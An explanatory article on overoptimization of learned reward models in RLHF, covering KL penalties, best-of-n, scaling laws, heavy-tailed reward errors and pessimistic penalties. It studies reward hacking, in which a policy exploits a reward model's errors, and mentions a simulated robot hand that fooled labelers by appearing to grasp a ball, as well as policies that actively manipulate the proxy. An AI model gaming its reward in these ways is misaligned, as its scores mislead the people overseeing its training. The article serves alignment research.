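# Methods for mitigating overoptimization of learned reward models

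## How a learned reward is optimized and how overoptimization is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

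The reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want. The model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and it scores some answers wrongly. Optimization raises the probability of high-scoring answers, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. At first, both the score and the real quality rise. Overoptimization is the later stage, in which further optimization raises the score but lowers the quality. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

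### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline as starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on examples of good responses. They then sample two responses to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask a person which is better. This gives a preference pair, consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, a distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The fine-tuned model from which it starts usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

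To turn pairs into scores, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A reward gap of one unit means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of two units means 88%. Developers fit the reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimizing

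L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ].

This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the loss, so a score has no meaning on its own. The loss also constrains the reward model only on the kinds of response that people compared, and the model's scores for other kinds are extrapolations.

### Optimizing the policy

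Policy-gradient training samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy's weights to make responses that did better than expected more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a second learned network to help estimate how much better than expected a response did. PPO also clips the objective so that moving a probability more than a set fraction (20%, say) from its recent value brings no further gain. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

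PPO's clipping limits the size of each step but not the total distance travelled. The usual way to limit the distance is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where the responses y come from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that confined itself to a tenth of the reference policy's probability mass, and kept the proportions within that tenth, would sit at log 10, or 2.3 nats. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

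The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference policy, reweighted exponentially by reward. At β = 0.5, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 7. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The formula makes no distinction between a unit of real quality and a unit of error, which is why a weak penalty is dangerous when the reward model is wrong.

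Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

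L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ) ].

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by the policy's log-ratio. Training needs no reinforcement learning or fresh samples. The reward is now implicit, but it is still estimated from a finite set of pairs.

Best-of-n sampling is cruder and changes no weights at all. One draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the highest. Its KL divergence has a simple formula. Suppose that each individual response is so improbable that repeats and ties never happen, and let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. Under the reference policy u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is

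KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, the formula gives a divergence of only about 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. Long free-form responses will usually meet that condition at moderate n, but one-word answers may well not.

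### From human labelers to a gold reward

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured overoptimization in models trained to summarize Reddit posts. They varied β to produce policies at different distances from the reference policy, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives an example of an overoptimized summary, for a post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

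Measurements of this kind are expensive because a curve needs many points, and the differences between neighbouring policies are so small that each takes many human labels to estimate. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its output as the truth. This output is called the gold reward, and most later work on mitigation uses the same method.

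Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, a broad collection of natural-language instructions, and labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n, and tracked the gold score throughout. All the models were from the GPT-3 family. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty because, in this setup, a penalty had not improved the gold score at a given KL divergence.

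The gold score rose and then fell, under both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and setting the initial policy's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, different for each method and each proxy. The literature also uses β for the penalty coefficient above, which is unrelated. The α term is the initial rate of improvement and the β term is the damage that builds up with distance.

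With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. At d = 5, the gain falls to zero.

| d | KL (nats) | n | Gold gain over the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.16 | 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
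| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Going from 147 samples to 1,400 raises the gain by 0.05, and going on to 60,000 lowers it by about 0.09. With these coefficients, best-of-n does little harm at any practical n. Reinforcement learning is the greater practical danger because it can move the policy much further from its starting point. Under the RL law, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. This is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

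The best-of-n law is better supported than the RL law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, then ran n up to 60,000 and found that the prediction held. The RL law fit and extrapolated better than several alternatives, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory law for the proxy score, though it grows very roughly in proportion to d.

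### What moves the curve

**Reward model size.** With 90,000 training comparisons and a fixed policy, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single α fit all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A bigger reward model therefore delayed and softened the decline in RL without making early progress much faster.

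**Amount of preference data.** More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above a threshold. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for random guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

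Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varied M from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the best gold score reached at any n up to 8,192. The peak followed a + b√(log M) closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, against 0.803 for a law in √M). A law in log M fit the smallest proxy about as well, and √(log M) was clearly better only for the two larger proxies. Under either logarithmic law, more data raises the peak slowly. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by about 40%.

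They also proved a ceiling in a simplified model where gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. No policy within a KL budget K can gain more than

s · √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), extra divergence has nothing left to buy. The theorem explains why the gain runs out, but not why it reverses. The proxy in its construction is the best estimate that the data allow, and for such a proxy the expected score and the expected gold reward are equal. A falling curve needs a proxy that is worse than that.

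**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence for a trend. As expected, the larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. More surprisingly, it did not exploit the proxy any faster. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

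**Method of optimization.** Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or the same deterioration. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its divergence grows with log n, whereas the divergence in RL without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that don't affect reward but still increase KL. A KL of 10 nats therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization for best-of-n and PPO, and comparing two mitigation methods at equal KL can be misleading if their policies diverge in different ways. RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead, although RL began with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

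### Noise and extrapolation

The proxy can differ from the gold reward because of two kinds of error, which call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls them regressional and extremal Goodhart and compares the distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Its example in *Embedded Agency* is drafting basketball players on height alone: height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest players are on average good but not the best. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normal with mean zero. Then the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score s is

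E[ X | X + Z = s ] = s · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) ).

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 0.75, and a response that scores 4 has a gold reward of 3 on average. The score overstates the gain, but because the fraction is always positive, a higher score still means a better response in expectation. This kind of noise therefore flattens the gold curve but cannot make it fall as selection on the score gets stronger.

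Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization takes the policy to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model may learn that longer answers are always better if they were better throughout its training comparisons. The policy then lengthens its answers past the point where length helps, so the score keeps rising while quality drops. The error grows with distance from the initial policy, as it must for the quality curve to fall. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the amount by which α falls short of the proxy score's slope as mostly regressional, and β as mostly extremal. On that interpretation, β is smaller for larger reward models because they extrapolate better.

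The argument that noise is harmless depends on the noise having light tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and noise and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But when the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds a related problem in KL-penalized training, where heavy-tailed error allows some policies to attain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. A falling curve is therefore evidence of extremal failure only if there is reason to think the errors are light-tailed.

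The same taxonomy also includes causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues expected this to look like selection on noise in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted laws might fail for models capable of it.

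### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

Some of the simplifications look fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels, while real judges disagree. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues repeated their measurements with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of the labels, and found the same dependence on M with a slightly looser fit.

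A bigger concern is that the gold model and the proxies in the 2022 experiments came from the same family. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that correlation between reward models might keep the results from applying to real settings. A proxy that makes the same mistakes as the gold model will seem more reliable when judged by that model than when judged by a person. Aouad and colleagues drew their gold model and proxies from different families, which helps, but both are still language models trained on comparisons. The coefficients are therefore specific to the setup. Stiennon and colleagues also saw the rise and fall with human judges, so that pattern is not an artifact.

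This setup's largest omission is the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which it defines as zero. Labelers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked, as when human feedback taught a simulated robotic hand to look as if it were grasping a ball. A policy can exploit that error too, and gold-reward curves don't measure it. A sample in Gao and colleagues' appendix shows how loosely the gold score can track the truth. The question is what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the response the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, it was a muddled sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

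## The KL penalty and its failure when errors are heavy-tailed

The most common defence against overoptimization is the penalty β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) in the training objective. It does not correct the reward model's errors, but it penalizes the policy for moving towards them. How well this works depends on how large the rarest errors are and whether they occur more often in bad responses than in good ones.

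### The penalty during training

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is a product of token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where y_t is the t-th token and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. In a typical PPO setup, the training code subtracts β times each term from the reward at that token, and adds the reward model's score at the last token. If the reference policy gives a token probability 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.6, the term is log 3, or 1.1. At β = 0.1 that token costs 0.11 units of reward. A token that the policy has made less likely earns a small bonus, and only the average over the policy's own samples, which is the KL divergence, can never be negative. GRPO, as DeepSeekMath defined it, puts the penalty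 in the loss instead and estimates it at each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π. This has the same average but is never negative for any single token.

Some developers fix β for the whole run. The effect of a fixed β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score changes the optimal policy exactly as halving β would. Other developers choose a target divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it, a practice that *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes as common. A controller raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when it is below.

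Besides keeping responses close to those on which the reward model trained, where its errors should be small on average, the penalty limits how common a rare response can become. If a class of responses has probability q under the reference policy and p under the trained policy, the divergence is at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

Suppose the reward model badly overrates one in a million of the reference policy's responses. A policy that produced such responses half the time would have a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats from the reference policy, but one that produced them one time in a thousand could have a divergence as low as 0.006 nats. These minimums depend on how often each policy produces the overrated responses, not on how much the reward model overrates them.

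### The gold reward at a given distance

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a reward model of the same size, varying β between runs. With strong penalties the divergence levelled off during training, and otherwise it kept growing. The gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, limiting the divergence without raising the gold score at any given divergence.

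The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider with the penalty than without it. The higher proxy score is consistent with the exact solution of the penalized objective, π_β, since no policy at the same divergence from the reference policy has a higher expected proxy reward. Training with a penalty favours the changes that raise the proxy score most per nat, whether or not they improve real quality.

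This result comes from one experiment with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. In the runs without a penalty, PPO's limit on the size of each step also slowed the drift from the initial policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

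### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee little damage when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so early stopping may not limit the damage. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if e^(at) · P(X > t) goes to infinity with t for every a > 0, which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power-law and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions.

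The central theorem is that if the distribution of rewards under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any positive budget ε, however small, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

The proof constructs one. Shift the rewards so that their mean is zero, and choose a high threshold t. Scale up all the probability above t evenly until it totals c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. Every reward in the enlarged part exceeds t, so the mean rises by about c or more. For large t, the divergence is at most about

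(c/t) · log( 1/P(U > t) ).

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL penalty approaches zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or above. Under an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the penalty approaches a constant. Under a normal tail, the logarithm grows roughly as t², so the penalty for exploiting a reward increases as the reward becomes more extreme.

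To put numbers on this, suppose that P(X > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1, and ignore utility for the moment. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million, and they average 20,000. A policy that raises their probability to one in a thousand gains about 20 units of mean reward for about 0.01 nats. Higher thresholds make the same gain cheaper:

| Threshold | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) |
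|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |

Raising the probability of the one-in-a-trillion errors to one in a thousand would increase the mean error by 2,000 units with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If the error were standard normal, raising its mean by m would require at least m²/2 nats, the divergence from shifting the whole distribution by m. The 0.0105 nats in the middle row would then raise the mean by at most 0.15.

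A second theorem extends the construction to language models. The model's token choices fully determine the finished text, and the reward depends only on that text. One can therefore reweight each complete response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then compute the token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. These probabilities define an ordinary policy with the same tiny divergence.

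Such a policy may be no more useful than the reference policy. A third theorem shows that if utility is light-tailed, the change in its mean goes to zero as the divergence does. The proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while the utility stays the same. *Catastrophic Goodhart* takes its title from this outcome.

The formula for the optimal policy fails under the same conditions. Its normalizing constant Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, and for a heavy-tailed reward that average is infinite however large β is. There is then no optimal policy, since some other policy always scores higher. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum, but they can still follow a heavy-tailed shape up to values large enough to dominate the average. Capping the reward prevents this, but can misrepresent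 the goal when large values are real, as with a trading agent's profits.

The failure can also occur without a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers a policy that draws responses from the reference policy until one scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected utility returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises, because a huge score nearly always comes from a huge error on an ordinary response. Best-of-n has some protection at any fixed n because it can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, whereas the policy in the table's middle row makes some responses 100,000 times as likely.

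### Light tails are not enough

When the error X is light-tailed and independent of the utility V, the KL penalty works as intended. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that in this case, if utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. When the tails fall faster than any exponential, the optimal policy reweights each response by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so utility rises as much as if the policy had optimized it directly at the same β. For example, if V and X are both standard normal, the optimal policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats gains 6.3 units of proxy reward, of which 3.2 are utility.

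Whether the error is independent of utility matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In a counterexample from the same paper, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Utility is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Only about one response in a billion has a utility above 6, so a score above 6 is over a million times likelier to come from a response with utility between −1 and 1 and a large error. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore selects these middling responses, and utility stops growing. The paper gives the limiting utility as 0, but the algebra gives 1, because responses at the top of the noisy band need the least error to reach a given score.

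Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a related result for best-of-n. They assumed that utility is bounded and that the error is normally distributed, with a variance that depends on utility. As n grows, the utility of the selected response approaches the level where the error variance is largest. If the reward model is noisiest on bad responses, best-of-n ends up worse than choosing at random.

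Real reward models often have this kind of noise. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, sampling 10,000 answers per problem from each language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. In those cases, if both sets of scores are normally distributed, the best wrong answer outscores the best correct one once enough answers are sampled.

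The same thing happens under a KL penalty. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are correct, that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that those of wrong answers are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Reweighting by exp(r/β) multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β − 0.345/β²), which rises at first and then falls:

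| β | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.69 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 67% |
| 0.345 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 18% |

This example reproduces the familiar pattern of overoptimization even though nothing in it is heavy-tailed. The KL penalty can prevent the damage here, but only if the developer picks a β near 0.69, and the developer can't use the proxy reward to find that value.

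### Measurements of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, *Catastrophic Goodhart* measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Pythia's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than normal, but its scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. The Llama texts are better evidence because random tokens poorly represent the output of a real reference policy, and they suggest a light tail.

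Sampling cannot reveal very rare responses, so the researchers also searched for them with a gradient-based method developed for finding text that makes chat models ignore their safety training. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its mean reward would be less than 0.03 higher. Best-of-n would gain far more reward by the time it reached the same divergence, at an n of about 1.7 million. This exploit is therefore useless under a KL penalty. However, the search covered a minute fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so better exploits may exist.

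If reward models have light-tailed errors, the declines that Gao and colleagues saw need another explanation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* favours the explanation that error and utility are dependent. But it does not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the open models, or that a stronger search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

Later measurements of scores also suggest light tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM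 Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report that tails vary widely between prompts and that some are heavy, but by this they mean that many responses score close to a fixed maximum reward.

These are all measurements of the score, while the theorems are about its error, and a light-tailed score is little evidence of whether high-scoring responses are good. Gui and colleagues tested whether they are, using 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers. With 32 responses to each prompt, they compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth with the overall accuracy. The top eighth was at least as accurate in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and the six exceptions were all on one set of programming problems. On those problems, choosing the program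 that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 gave an accuracy 16.5 percentage points lower than choosing one at random.

They also tested which measurements could predict where a limit on n would help on fresh data. The accuracy of the top-scoring responses predicted this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of the scores in the upper tail, which doesn't take correctness into account, had an AUC of only 0.36. No sample can establish what happens when n exceeds the sample's size. Gui and colleagues proved that a small heavy-tailed component can leave the results for every observed n almost unchanged and still bring the accuracy back to the average at some larger n.

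### Whether training would find the exploits

The theorem about heavy tails shows that certain policies exist, but not that training leads to them. A policy learns from the responses it samples. If an exploit has a probability of one in 100 million, a run that samples a million responses has only about a 1% chance of encountering it, unless earlier changes to the policy make it more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also acknowledges that low-divergence exploits are only one family of high-scoring policies. With a fixed β, it expects the reward and the divergence to grow together, so utility could grow too.

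The paper is more pessimistic about adaptive coefficients that hold the divergence at a target. It argues from a toy model in which the policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, the frequency of its exploits and the size of the error in each exploit. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, the policy loses much of it by exploiting less often but very little by letting its ordinary responses get worse. With the divergence held fixed, the policy would then lower the quality of its ordinary responses so that it could make the errors larger. The paper does not test this experimentally.

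Zhang and colleagues made proxy rewards heavy-tailed artificially by raising the size of each score to the power κ and keeping its sign. At κ = 8, a score of 2 became 256 and a score of 0.5 became 0.004. This preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would pick the same ones as before. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards using GRPO with a KL penalty at β = 1, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With κ at 6, 8 or 10, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising. The collapse came as the KL divergence grew, so these runs did not find the near-zero-divergence policies that the theorem describes. The transformation may also have weakened the penalty relative to the reward, because it enlarged the highest scores while β stayed the same.

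In a second experiment, heavy tails emerged without any such transformation. Zhang and colleagues passed the policy's token numbers straight to a reward model with a different vocabulary and left out the prompt, so that the policy could search for meaningless sequences with high scores. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier than normal, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Ordinary training doesn't give a policy this access to the reward model's inputs, but the experiment shows that a policy under a KL penalty can find extreme errors when they are accessible. A sample of ordinary responses taken before training may not include any of these errors.

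## Coverage, pessimism and penalties stricter than KL

A KL penalty increases only slightly when a policy makes a very rare response much more common, even if the reward model badly overrates that response. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset, use a measure of distance between policies that does limit the harm from such responses, and this measure leads to penalties stricter than KL.

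### Coverage and reward error

The coverage coefficient of a policy is

C(π) = E_π[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

the average, over the policy's own responses, of how many times likelier the policy makes each response than the reference policy does. It equals 1 for the reference policy and has no upper limit. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A policy that always gives one response of reference probability 1/10,000 therefore has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats, but a coverage coefficient of 10,000.

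The coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL) and can be far larger. The three policies in the earlier table of heavy-tailed errors have KL divergences of 0.60, 0.0105 and 0.00015 nats, but all three have a coverage coefficient of about 101.

Coverage matters because it bounds how wrong the reward model can be about a new policy. Let e be the reward model's error on a response, and let ε be its root-mean-square size on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

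|E_π[e]| = |E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · e ]| ≤ √E_ref[ (π/π_ref)² ] · √E_ref[e²] = ε · √C(π).

Suppose the reward model overrates the one-in-10,000 response by 100 units and scores every other response correctly. Its root-mean-square error is then 1. Its error on a policy that always gives that response is 100, which is √10,000 times as large.

KL gives a comparable bound only if the average of exp(e/β) under the reference policy is finite for some β, which roughly means that the errors have light tails. The coverage bound requires only finite variance, so it holds for log-normal errors and many power laws, but not for the errors in that table, whose variance is infinite.

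Best-of-n has a fairly small coverage coefficient. Under the assumptions behind the usual KL formula for best-of-n, the coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, which is 500 for n = 1,000. If reinforcement learning moves a policy 10 nats from the reference policy, the coefficient is at least 22,000, so the policy's average reward error could be nearly 150 times ε.

### Why pessimism helps

Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward, Ĵ(π) the reward model's estimate of it, and b(π) a bound on the difference, such as ε√C(π). A greedy method picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. Its shortfall against a target policy π*, J(π*) − J(π̂), can reach b(π*) + b(π̂), because the reward model may underrate π* and overrate π̂. Since nobody knows in advance which policy the optimizer will choose, a guarantee for a greedy method must allow for the worst coverage of any policy it could choose.

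A pessimistic method maximizes Ĵ(π) − b(π) instead. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − b(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2b(π*).

The guarantee now depends only on the target's coverage, not on the error on the chosen policy. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. If the target's coefficient is 2 and the worst policy's is 10,000, the greedy guarantee needs about 5,000 times as much data as the pessimistic one. The reference policy can also serve as the target, so a pessimistic method never ends up much worse than its starting point.

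Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this difference can determine whether learning from comparisons works. They assumed that the true reward is a linear function θ · φ(x, y) of known features φ, such as the last-layer activations of a pretrained model. Minimizing the usual reward-model loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, which is accurate along directions in which the compared responses often differed but may be badly wrong along others.

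Their pessimistic method considers every θ in an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in well-covered directions and wide in the rest. For each policy, it finds the lowest average reward that any θ in the ellipsoid gives, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. In one problem with four possible responses, the greedy policy has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

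Developers cannot directly compute this worst case when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggested that penalizing divergence from the original policy, as in InstructGPT, already adds some pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty adds too little.

They illustrate this with four responses. A safe response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth response is common and has a reward of 0. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in 100 comparisons. The data then can't show which rare response is the good one, and the fitted reward model may swap their rewards. The table shows the results when it does, with the shortfall measured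 relative to always giving the safe response.

| Policy | Safe response | Overrated response | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.30 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.22 | 83% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.03 |

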